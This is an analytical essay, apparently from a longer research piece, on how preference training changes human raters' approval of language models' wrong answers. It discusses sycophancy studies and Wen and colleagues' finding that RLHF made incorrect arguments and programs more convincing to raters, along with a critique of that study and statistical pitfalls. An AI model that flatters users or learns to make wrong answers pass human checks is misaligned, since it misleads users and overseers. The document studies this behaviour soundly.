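The best-studied way for an assistant to lose a right answer is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After each answer, they replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Assistants sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one, even when they had said they were confident. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a separate test, tentatively suggesting a wrong answer along with the question lowered accuracy by up to 27%, the drop for LLaMA 2.

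*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues found that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. That is a lot of new errors, all on questions the model could answer. But the study compares two answers within one conversation, both given after training.

Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly gave biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. A second model also gave more biased feedback, and it more often changed its answers to fit users' beliefs. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

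Preference training can therefore make a model more likely to give up a right answer, but mainly when the user has expressed an opinion. This would rarely happen in a rater study that uses plain questions about a passage. Even for conversations that contain an opinion, we can only guess how training changes the mix of easy and hard questions among the wrong answers, because Sharma and colleagues did not report whether the assistants gave up right answers to easy questions more often than to hard ones.

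### A measured shift in the mix

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) published counts in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* from which one can calculate a change in the mix directly, though they were not studying rater approval. They tested whether training a model to avoid gender stereotypes affects how it treats other characteristics, such as age, religion or physical appearance. They took three models that already followed instructions (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and gave them further preference training by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without using a reward model. The preferred answer in each pair was the correct one, so the training did not depend on human approval.

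The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Half of its questions are ambiguous. For example, the text mentions a male and a female teacher, the question is which one is good, and the right choice is "not answerable". The other half give enough information to answer. The researchers trained only on gender questions and then tested on all the others.

Taking ambiguous and clear questions together, accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models. For physical appearance, the rise hid a loss on the ambiguous questions:

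| Physical-appearance questions, before → after | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 69% → 75% | 63% → 66% | 77% → 81% |
| Accuracy, ambiguous questions | 89% → 78% | 58% → 43% | 88% → 86% |
| Accuracy, clear questions | 47% → 72% | 68% → 88% | 67% → 76% |
| Ambiguous share of wrong answers (calculated from the published counts) | 18% → 45% | 57% → 83% | 26% → 37% |

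On ambiguous questions, accuracy fell by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points, as models that had rightly chosen "not answerable" now more often picked a person. Llama 3.1 also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. Averaging over characteristics hid these losses too, because average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 3 points in each model. One of the paper's p-values for Qwen is 1.611, which is impossible, so its significance tests call for some caution, but the physical-appearance accuracies and counts agree with each other in all three models.

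Paraschou and colleagues connect their result to Simpson's paradox. It is not a reversal, because accuracy fell on ambiguous questions and rose on clear ones. A reversal was hardly possible in any case. Accuracy counts every question, and half the questions were ambiguous both before and after training, so the pooled figure is close to a plain average of the two contexts. (Mistral's proportions differ slightly because it gave more answers in the required format after training.)

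The last row of the table matters most for a rater study because the false-positive rate counts only wrong answers. Although the models faced the same questions before and after training, the share of their wrong answers that came from ambiguous questions rose by about 26 points in two models and by 11 in the third. If, for illustration, raters approved wrong answers to ambiguous questions 40 points more often than wrong answers to clear ones, a 26-point shift would raise the pooled rate by about 10 points. The pooled rate would still rise by about 5 points even if raters approved wrong answers 5 points less often on both kinds of question.

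Ambiguity is different from difficulty, and this training drilled the models on only one type of question. Ordinary preference training covers many more types and may change the mix of errors less. Still, the figures show that a short run of preference training can substantially change a model's mix of errors while its overall accuracy moves by only three to six points.

### Do raters miss more errors on hard questions?

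Zhou and colleagues also studied how people check models' answers. They recruited participants online, most of them not experts, and asked them to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers then measured how often participants accepted wrong answers as correct at each difficulty level.

The researchers hoped to find a safe region of easy questions, where the model rarely errs and people catch the errors it does make. They found one only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams. An anagram may take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. On the other tasks, people often accepted wrong answers even to easy questions. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject answers more often as the questions got harder.

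That last result doesn't establish whether approval of wrong answers varies with difficulty. In an invented case, a model gives 100 answers to easy questions, 20 of them wrong, and 100 answers to hard questions, 80 of them wrong. Raters reject 30 answers in each set, so the rejection rate is the same at both levels. If they choose at random, they approve 70% of the wrong answers at both levels. But if they reject 16 of the 20 wrong answers on easy questions and choose at random only on hard ones, they approve 20% of the wrong answers on easy questions and 70% on hard ones.

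The way the study counts errors adds a similar difficulty. The share of checked answers that are wrong but accepted depends partly on how often the model is wrong, so calculating the false-positive rate requires dividing by the number of wrong answers at each level. The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers, but that is the raters' error rate and can't be used as the false-positive rate.

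The gap most likely depends on the task. It should be small for anagrams, which stay easy to check even when they are hard to solve, and large for long sums, since few people will check 20 digits for an online survey. A rater study that mixed the two would have a gap in between.

### Misconceptions that are harder to refute

Sharma and colleagues offer more direct evidence that judges do worse on hard material. They collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Vaccines are dangerous" is in the easiest level, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" is in the hardest. For each misconception, a user states it and asks for a comment, and the researchers compared a truthful reply with a sycophantic one that argues persuasively that the user is right.

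The reward model used in training Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the truthful reply also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but at the hardest level it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each sycophantic reply with a truthful one that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as difficulty rose.

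People wrote the bare corrections, and the other replies came from a model that the researchers had prompted to be truthful or sycophantic. Because the study did not compare replies from before and after preference training, the result cannot show whether that training changed anyone's approval rate. The task also differs from a rater study's. People are less likely to choose the worse of two replies by accident than to approve a single wrong one, because the better reply points out the mistake.

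The difficulty levels also have a weakness. The researchers warn that some of their "misconceptions" may be true, and Claude 2 would tend to rate a true statement as likely to be true. Mislabelled statements would therefore collect in the hardest levels, where a crowd-worker who preferred the "sycophantic" reply might be right. The reward model's results may also be partly circular, because it shared some of its training data with Claude 2 and may share its mistaken beliefs. Both problems would make the decline in judgement look steeper than it is, but they probably don't account for all of it.

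If judges miss more errors on hard questions, the two conditions for a reversal may have a common cause. When a reward model cannot recognise a hard error, training on its scores does not penalise that error. In one experiment, the researchers drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model prompted to be sycophantic, and had the reward model pick the best. At the hardest level, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic, against about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. Training on such judgements would correct easy errors but leave many hard ones, which human raters also find hardest to catch.

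### When raters distrust hard questions

Raters might instead become more suspicious as questions get harder. A rater who cannot follow a long proof may reject it by default. Raters would then approve wrong answers less often on hard questions than on easy ones, and a shift towards hard questions would lower the pooled rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters approve 60% of wrong answers on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two, the pooled rate is 45%. After training, the approval rates rise to 65% and 35%, but three quarters of the wrong answers are now on hard questions, so the pooled rate falls to 42.5%. Researchers looking only at the pooled rate would report that the model's errors had become easier to catch, even though raters had become worse at catching them on both easy and hard questions.

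The checking study by Zhou and colleagues gives this pattern little support, since people did not reject more answers as difficulty rose. However, their participants were mostly non-experts in an online survey, and the wording of the verdict could matter as much as who the raters are. Under the 50% rule that Wen and colleagues used, a rater who runs out of time on a hard question and enters exactly 50% counts as not approving the answer. If many raters do this, approval will drop on hard questions even if no one has spotted an error. If the same people had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" for the same answers, the gap could reverse.

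None of the studies described here shows a full reversal in rater approval. Zhou and colleagues had people check answers at every difficulty level, but did not report how approval of wrong answers changed between the raw and shaped-up versions of one model. Sharma and colleagues varied difficulty, but did not compare a model before and after training. Paraschou and colleagues compared models before and after training, but measured accuracy and used no raters. Researchers could test for a reversal by showing raters the wrong answers from the three LLaMA-2 pairs, without saying which version wrote them, and comparing approval at each difficulty level on the 0-to-100 scale.

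## How did the main before-and-after study keep the questions the same?

Wen and colleagues used reading questions and programming problems to compare raters' approval before and after training, a comparison missing from the studies in the previous section. To make the comparison fair, they computed the false-positive rate only on both-wrong questions, which the model answers wrongly both before and after training.

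### The models, the rewards and the raters

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question has four possible answers, but Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and the model had to write a Python program to solve each one.

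The researchers used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Both models had seven billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as text-davinci-003. The researchers first trained each model to imitate example answers and used this version as the model before preference training. They then trained it further with RLHF.

For the reading task, the study ran the RLHF stage twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward model imitated the verdicts people gave on answers and arguments in an earlier study. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and say which is better.

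For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how raters check programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests, meaning those that programs from the untrained copy passed most often. This rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests. RLHF on the programming task thus pushed the model towards programs that a hurried rater would accept.

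Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped some after a training phase, including readers who always accepted the model's arguments. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the average recruit.

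Raters gave their confidence that an answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues set the payments to discourage the 50% choice, "unsure". A rater who chose 75% for a program earned $4 if the program was right and $2 if it was wrong, while a rater who chose "unsure" always earned $2. This should make raters who run out of time less likely to choose 50%, though some will still prefer to admit that they don't know.

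### The rates on both-wrong questions

| False-positive rate on both-wrong questions | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The rises given as "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the abstract of Wen and colleagues are in percentage points. The first is a rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, whereas a relative rise of 24.1% would end at 50.9%. In relative terms, raters approved wrong answers 59%, 50% and 62% more often after training.

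Training cannot shift the mix in these comparisons. Let $B$ be the set of both-wrong questions and $n$ their number. For each question $q$ in that set, let $a_q$ be the share of raters who approve the earlier answer and $a'_q$ the share who approve the later one. If every question counts equally, the change in the false-positive rate is

$$F'_B - F_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q \in B} \left(a'_q - a_q\right).$$

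Every question appears once before and once after training, so each difficulty level makes up the same share of the questions both times, and Kitagawa's mix effect is zero.

Comparing the models only on questions both got wrong keeps the mix of questions the same however they are sorted, even by features that nobody has recorded. Comparing the models within difficulty levels controls for less, because it removes only the shifts that the chosen levels capture. For example, a researcher who sorts by passage length may miss that the trained model's mistakes have moved towards questions about tone.

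Raters therefore approved more wrong answers on at least some kinds of question, but the rise could be concentrated in one group. Wen and colleagues don't break the false-positive rate down by difficulty, so the 24-point rise could be the same on all questions, or it could be 48 points on half of them and zero on the rest. The figures also cover only questions that the model still answered wrong after training, a limit discussed in the next section.

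### Same question, same mistake?

The reading task controls for the wrong answer as well as the question. Each question has only one wrong option, so when both copies of the model are wrong, they have chosen the same answer and only their arguments differ.

In one of the study's examples, the question is what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both copies wrongly answer that publishers would have more money. The untrained copy gives a loose argument about lower costs and more submissions. The trained copy presents what look like quotations, with economic studies and sums in billions of dollars. The rater who saw the trained copy's answer agreed with it and cited the statistics. Elsewhere, raters noticed that the untrained copy began by defending one option and ended by defending the other; the trained copy was more consistent.

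Both copies can fail the same programming problem with very different programs. Wen and colleagues show one pair of wrong programs in which the untrained copy's passes 58.3% of the official tests and the trained copy's passes 26.8%, and another in which the untrained copy's passes none and the trained copy's passes 26.8%. The trained copy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the untrained copy's typically failed the first. The trained copy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which makes errors harder to find by reading.

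So the 18.3-point rise on programming compares different mistakes on the same problems. This is not a mix effect, because training produced the new mistakes and the study set out to measure raters' approval of them. But keeping the questions the same holds less constant in programming than in the reading task.

The questions are also guaranteed to be the same only within a single before-and-after pair. The reading model before RLHF was the same in both runs, yet raters approved 41.0% of its both-wrong answers in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. Which questions are both-wrong depends partly on the trained copy, so the two runs used different sets of questions. Chance and the choice of raters may also explain some of the gap. The difference between a rise of 24.1 points and one of 23.5 is therefore weak evidence about which reward model does more harm.

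The same caution applies to another check in the study. The researchers also trained copies of the model with the gold label itself as the reward, and had raters judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards mattered, but a more accurate model has a different, and probably smaller, set of both-wrong questions.

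### Keeping the raters comparable

Differences between raters could also distort the comparison. If lenient raters happened to see more of the trained copy's answers, approval would rise for that reason alone. Wen and colleagues assigned questions to raters at random and never showed a rater the same question twice, because a second look might make the rater better at judging it. Different people therefore rated the two answers to each question, so the questions match exactly but the raters match only on average.

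The researchers also compared each rater's error rate on the two copies. On reading, it rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. On programming, it rose for 90%. A paired test gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading comparisons and 0.049 for programming. The programming evidence is weak, as expected with ten raters, but the reading results did not come from a few easily fooled people.

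Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained copy. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both copies. On the programming task, they spent 558 of the 600 seconds allowed on the trained copy's programs and 540 on the untrained copy's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained copy's programs.

### How the researchers chose 250 questions

Wen and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the two copies agreed in correctness. They drew 200 of their 250 questions from those where both copies were right or both were wrong, balanced between the two, which gives about 100 both-wrong questions. (The published rates aren't whole percentages, so the number of verdicts was not exactly 100.) They drew the other 50 from questions that only one copy got right. A random draw might have included few both-wrong questions, because two copies that each get half the questions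 right, with unrelated mistakes, are both wrong on only a quarter of them.

The both-wrong questions in the sample are a random draw from all both-wrong questions, so the false-positive rate needs no adjustment. The other three measures (correctness, approval and the raters' error rate) need adjusting because the sample differs from the full set. For instance, in invented example D, a model answers 1,000 programming problems before and after training and gets 35% right both times.

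| Invented example D | All problems | In the sample | Problems each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies right | 230 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Both copies wrong | 530 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Right only before training | 120 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Right only after training | 120 | 25 | 4.8 |

In the raw sample, each copy is right on 125 of 250 problems, or 50%. Weighting each sampled problem by the number of problems it represents brings accuracy back to 35%. Wen and colleagues describe this kind of adjustment, reweighting raters' responses according to the sampling procedure.

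In the later sections, and elsewhere in the literature on comparing rates, "reweighting" means giving both models the same mix of difficulty levels. The reweighting in example D instead restores each copy's own mix from before the researchers drew a sample, so it corrects for the sampling but not for differences in difficulty.

Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers on easy problems and 60% on hard ones, both before and after training. Half of the 530 problems that the model gets wrong both times are easy. Training fixes 120 easy problems and breaks 120 hard ones, so there are 650 wrong answers before training and 650 after. Raters approve 236 of them (36.3%) before and 284 (43.7%) after. A perfectly reweighted sample would reproduce both rates, including the 7.4-point rise, which comes entirely from the changed mix of easy and hard problems. On the 530 problems that the model gets wrong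 both times, the approval rate is 40% before and after training.

### What happened to the pooled rate

Wen and colleagues did not publish a false-positive rate over all wrong answers, but readers can recover how much it changed, at least approximately, from the other measures. Approval counts the right answers that raters approve and the wrong answers that they approve. The error rate counts the wrong answers that they approve and the right answers that they reject. Adding the two therefore counts the approved wrong answers twice and every right answer once. Subtracting correctness removes the right answers, and halving what is left gives

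$$\text{share of answers both wrong and approved} = \frac{\text{approval} + \text{error rate} - \text{correctness}}{2}.$$

The invented table in the first section can be used to check the formula. Before training, approval was 55%, the error rate 35% and correctness 50%, so the formula gives 20%, which matches the table's 40 approved wrong answers out of 200. Dividing that 20% by the 50% of answers that were wrong gives the pooled rate of 40%.

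The same formula uses the published changes in approval and in the error rate. For the general reward model, Wen and colleagues also report that correctness fell by 1.8 points. For the other two comparisons, they say that correctness barely increased, so the calculation below treats it as constant. Correctness was about 52% before training and about 50% after it for the general reward model, about 50% for the task-specific one, and about 35% for programming.

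| Calculated from the published figures | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in raters' error rate | +15.6 | +7.4 | +14.4 |
| Change in correctness | taken as 0 | −1.8 | taken as 0 |
| Change in share of all answers both wrong and approved | +10.8 | +9.3 | +14.4 |
| Approximate change in pooled false-positive rate | +22 | +17 | +22 |
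| Published change on both-wrong questions | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |

For the task-specific reward model and for programming, the rise is the change in the fourth row divided by the share of answers that are wrong, which is 50% for reading and 65% for programming. The calculation for the general reward model needs one more step because the share of wrong answers grew from 48% to about 50%. The result depends on the pooled rate before training, which is unknown. If that rate was close to the 46.7% on both-wrong questions, the rise is 17 points. The largest and smallest starting rates consistent with the published error rate give rises of about 16 and 19 points.

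Assuming constant correctness has little effect on the results. If accuracy had changed by two points in either direction, the rise for programming would still be between 21 and 23 points, and the rise for the task-specific reward model would be between 19 and 24.

The pooled rate and the both-wrong rate rose in all three comparisons, so a researcher who ignored the mix of questions would have reached the same conclusion about the direction of the change. But on reading with the general reward model, the pooled rate rose about 6 points less than the both-wrong rate, and on programming it rose about 4 points more. A change in the mix could produce these gaps, but so could chance, because the two measures differ only in the questions that just one copy got wrong, and the researchers sampled only 50 of those for each comparison.

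### Was the model reading the passages?

The model answered about half of the two-option reading questions correctly both before and after training, which looks odd because guessing would do as well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found out why when they tried to build on the published code.

The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, to compare the cut and uncut passages, and it rated 86–88% of the cut ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but no passage, so their scores could not reflect whether an argument was true to the text, and the model had little to learn except how to sound right.

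Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model. As in the original, the model's reward went up and its accuracy slipped. They noticed that the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already chose "B" 88.5% of the time.

Next they gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that can take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, so training on the same kind of human preferences made the model better at the task. When they went back to the cut passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or the prompt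 as well as on the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues recruited no raters, though, so nobody knows whether people would approve more or fewer of the repaired model's wrong answers. They also repaired only one of the three setups. The task-specific reward model had the same missing passages, so similar doubts apply to it. The case is weaker for programming. The training code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but they did not retrain that model. They consider the general risk plausible but think the flaws inflated the reported effect.

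Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that raters with three minutes cannot check a long text against every argument, and that a reward model that does not see the passage imitates this weakness. They added that popular training software often cuts inputs short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They defended the word "unintended" because they had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, though they granted that intention is a matter of degree. They also called their system a model organism, meaning one built to study a fault.

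The reply is reasonable about intention but weaker about realism. The paper presented its pipeline as standard practice and did not mention the cut passages. The raters also had the passage on screen, so they had information that neither the model nor the reward model received.

This doesn't undermine the comparison of approval rates, because raters judged the two copies' actual answers to the same questions and found the later copy's arguments more convincing. But the re-examination weakens the claim that ordinary preference training would produce such arguments.

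### Why a more accurate model needs the guard more

The letter habit also explains why the difficulty mix of the wrong answers probably changed little on the reading questions. A model that nearly always answers "B" is wrong when the right answer is "A". If "A" and "B" are right equally often at every difficulty level, the model makes mistakes at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, both before and after training. Its wrong answers then have about the same mix of difficulty as the full set of questions. The both-wrong restriction was meant to guard against a shift in this mix, which was unlikely with this model.

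By contrast, a model that learns to read the passages would probably improve most on questions whose answers are easy to find, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be on hard questions. Invented example E assumes this pattern and uses the repaired model's accuracies, 49% before training and 72% after.

| Invented example E | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on easy questions | 255 of 500 | 60 of 500 |
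| Wrong answers on hard questions | 255 of 500 | 220 of 500 |
| Hard share of wrong answers | 50% | 79% |
| Pooled rate, if raters approve 20% of easy and 60% of hard wrong answers | 204 of 510 (40%) | 144 of 280 (51%) |

The pooled rate rises by 11 points with no change in the raters, about half as much as the rises that Wen and colleagues reported. If raters had become 10 points better at catching errors at both levels, the pooled rate would still have risen by about a point, even though the rate at each level fell.

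Restricting the comparison to questions that both models got wrong would prevent this, but it would leave out a larger share of the wrong answers than in the original study. If the untrained model's guesses are unrelated to which questions the trained model later misses, both are wrong on only about 143 of the 1,000 questions in example E. The restricted rate would then omit roughly 70% of the answers that the model got wrong before training, most of them on easy questions.

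## Which comparison answers which question?

In example A, after preference training, raters caught a larger share of the model's mistakes on both easy and hard questions, yet they approved a larger share of its mistakes overall. Both findings are true, but the numbers alone aren't enough to choose which one to act on, because the right decision can differ between two cases with identical tables.

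Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, imagined 80 patients, 40 of whom received a treatment. Half of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among both the men and the women, the recovery rate was ten points higher for the untreated. The treatment looked better overall because most of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often than women with or without treatment. Lindley and Novick concluded that a new patient is better off untreated, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex.

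They then applied the same numbers to a farming example. The treated and untreated patients became white and black varieties of a plant, recovery became a high yield, and men and women became tall and short plants. The white variety yields more overall but less among tall plants and less among short ones. This time the farmer should go by the total and plant the white variety, because a farmer can choose the seed but not how tall it will grow. Unlike a patient's sex, which treatment cannot change, a plant's height can depend on its variety. If white plants tend to grow tall and tall plants yield more, then height is one of the ways the white variety produces its yield.

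The figures are the same in both stories, so the difference must come from knowledge of what causes what. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, notes that educators have begun to use the paradox to teach this limit of statistical methods. Lindley and Novick advise starting from the new case to which the figures will apply and asking which recorded cases it resembles.

In a rater study, a question's difficulty is like a patient's sex, because researchers fix it before they compare the models. Whether a model answers the question wrongly is more like a plant's height, because training partly determines it.

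### What each rate measures

For a wrong answer that a user is about to read, the pooled rate gives the chance that the user will accept it, provided that users ask the same mix of questions as the study and check answers about as carefully as the raters did. In example A, that chance rises from 40% to 48.3% after preference training. The rise is real, so a company that relies on staff to catch the model's mistakes should plan for it.

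To find out whether wrong answers became more convincing, one should compare approval on the same kind of question before and after training. The rates within each difficulty level do this approximately. The rate on both-wrong questions, which Wen and colleagues used, does it exactly, but only for questions the model fails both times.

### Training affects which answers are wrong

The rates within difficulty levels are approximate because the two copies of the model still get different questions wrong at each level. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule, which they credit to a 1984 paper by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. When a treatment affects an intermediate variable, a comparison of cases with the same observed value of that variable has no valid causal interpretation unless the value is as good as random, given the treatment and the recorded background facts. Here the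 treatment is training and the intermediate variable is correctness, so the exception would apply if only chance decided which questions of equal difficulty each copy got wrong.

Rosenbaum allowed exceptions for studies in which researchers only observe who gets a treatment. In a passage that the blogger state0610 (2015) quotes, he writes that adjusting for something measured after the treatment may be advisable if it stands in for a missing earlier measurement, as second-year test scores might stand in for scores from before high school. It may also be advisable if the groups differ a lot on something the treatment should hardly have affected. Neither exception fits a rater study well. Researchers can record a question's difficulty directly, so they don't need correctness as a substitute, and correctness is one of the main things developers hope training will change.

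### The low birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists argued for decades over a similar comparison. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to be born underweight, and underweight babies are more likely to die. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* describes Yerushalmy's finding that among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers died less often than those of non-smokers. Above about 3,000 g, and among all babies together, those of smokers died more often. Similar reversals appear when researchers compare twins with single babies, or mothers who have high blood pressure with mothers who don't.

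According to *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death*, such results raised doubts about whether smoking was harmful to newborns. The article credits Hernández-Díaz and colleagues with showing how the pattern can arise even though smoking does harm. A baby can be underweight because the mother smoked, or because of something worse, such as malnutrition or a birth defect. Smoking is probably the reason if the mother smoked, but if she did not, there must be another cause, which is often more dangerous. The comparison is therefore between babies who are small because of smoking and babies who are small because they are ill. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* points out that this comparison would be unfair even if researchers had measured every difference between smokers and non-smokers, because low weight and death share other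 causes that were not measured.

In a rater study, a wrong answer corresponds to an underweight baby, and training corresponds to smoking. Suppose training introduces a new and fairly harmless kind of mistake. In invented example F, the model answers 1,000 questions of the same difficulty. Before training, it fails only on 200 questions that have a subtle trap in the wording, which nobody has recorded. After training, it still fails on those and also makes careless slips on 200 others.

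| Invented example F, one difficulty level | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions: approved / wrong | 100 / 200 (50%) | 100 / 200 (50%) |
| Careless slips: approved / wrong | none | 20 / 200 (10%) |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 200 (50%) | 120 / 400 (30%) |

Training doubled the number of wrong answers, and raters approve 20 more of them than before. The false-positive rate still falls by 20 points, because the added wrong answers are easier to catch than the original ones, which are as hard to catch as before. Small babies of smokers look healthier than other small babies for the same reason, since smoking adds mild cases to the group. A researcher who looked only at the rate might wrongly report that training had made the model's errors much easier to catch. Stratification does not help because there is only one level.

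### Four kinds of question

As in example D, questions fall into four kinds, depending on whether the model gets them right before and after training: both-wrong, newly right (wrong only before), newly wrong (wrong only after) and right both times.

This is the idea behind principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* because the standard ways of adjusting for a variable measured after treatment do not estimate causal effects. They group cases by the pair of values that this variable would take with and without treatment. Treatment cannot move a case from one group to another, since each group is defined by what happens under both conditions. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes the groups as playing the same role as facts recorded before treatment.

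Medical researchers use the method when some patients die before the end of a trial. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives the example of a drug meant to improve quality of life, which is undefined for patients who have died. Comparing the survivors in the two arms may be unfair, because if the drug keeps frail patients alive, the treated survivors may feel worse on average than the untreated ones even though the drug harmed nobody. The fair comparison covers only the patients who would have survived with or without the drug.

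Approval of a wrong answer has the same gap in it, because it does not exist when the answer is right. Being wrong therefore corresponds to being alive, which is an odd match but an exact one:

| Kind of question | Matching patient | Raters' verdicts on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both-wrong | Survives with or without the drug | Before and after training |
| Newly right | Survives only without the drug | Before training only |
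| Newly wrong | Survives only with the drug | After training only |
| Right both times | Dies with or without the drug | None |

Only both-wrong questions have two verdicts to subtract from one another. To see how the other kinds affect the pooled rate, let $n_B$, $n_R$ and $n_W$ be the numbers of both-wrong, newly right and newly wrong questions, and let $a$ be the approval rate of the wrong answers in each kind, with a prime for after training. Then

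$$F = \frac{n_B\,a_B + n_R\,a_R}{n_B + n_R}, \qquad F' = \frac{n_B\,a'_B + n_W\,a'_W}{n_B + n_W}.$$

The difference $a'_B - a_B$ compares raters' verdicts on the two copies' wrong answers to the same questions. There is no $a'_R$, because the trained copy has no wrong answers to the newly right questions, and no $a_W$, because the untrained copy has no wrong answers to the newly wrong ones. Subtracting $a_R$ from $a'_W$ would compare raters' verdicts on two sets of questions that don't overlap.

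Rater studies have an advantage over trials here. Researchers can put the same question to the model before and after preference training and see whether each version gets it wrong. A patient in a trial either receives the treatment or doesn't, so doctors can't see both outcomes and never learn for certain whether, for example, the patient would have survived only with treatment. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, which studied remote care for patients at home, has to assume that the care never caused the death of anyone who would otherwise have lived, and even then it can classify only some patients with certainty.

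A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same copy can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Even when training seems to have corrected an answer, the trained copy may still get the question wrong one time in five. Asking every question many times would give researchers wrong answers from both copies on more of the questions, but they would still have no pair of wrong answers for a question that one copy always gets right.

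### New mistakes may differ from old ones

On questions the model gets wrong both before and after training, its wrong answers could become much more convincing, while its wrong answers to questions it previously got right are easy to catch. The reverse could also happen, and there are reasons to expect either.

When preference training turns a right answer into a wrong one, the reward model may have scored the wrong answer higher because it sounded better. Such mistakes would be unusually appealing, so the approval rate on both-wrong questions would understate how often people approve the trained model's errors. But the new mistakes may also be side effects of training on something else, like the slips in example F. The model used to answer these questions correctly, so many of them are probably easy, and a rater may spot the error at once.

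The data from Wen and colleagues are of little help because only about half of the 50 sampled questions that just one copy got right would be newly wrong. A rate based on about 25 questions could easily be off by ten points or more.

Statisticians have raised a related objection to principal stratification in general. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* notes that the group under study may be small or even empty, and that an effect on such a group may play an unclear role in decisions. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, likewise asks users of the method to clarify what it adds to estimating the effects they care about. Rater studies can identify which questions belong to the group, so the objection about unknown membership does not apply to them, but the one about decisions does. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to consider all its mistakes, and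 mistakes on both-wrong questions are only some of them, sometimes a small minority.

### Selecting correct answers in a reasoning test

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measures how much this kind of selection changes a rate in practice, in an area where researchers select right answers instead of wrong ones. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test whether that reasoning produces the answer. They can do this by changing an intermediate step and checking whether the final answer changes as it should. Some studies report the result only for problems the model originally solved correctly.

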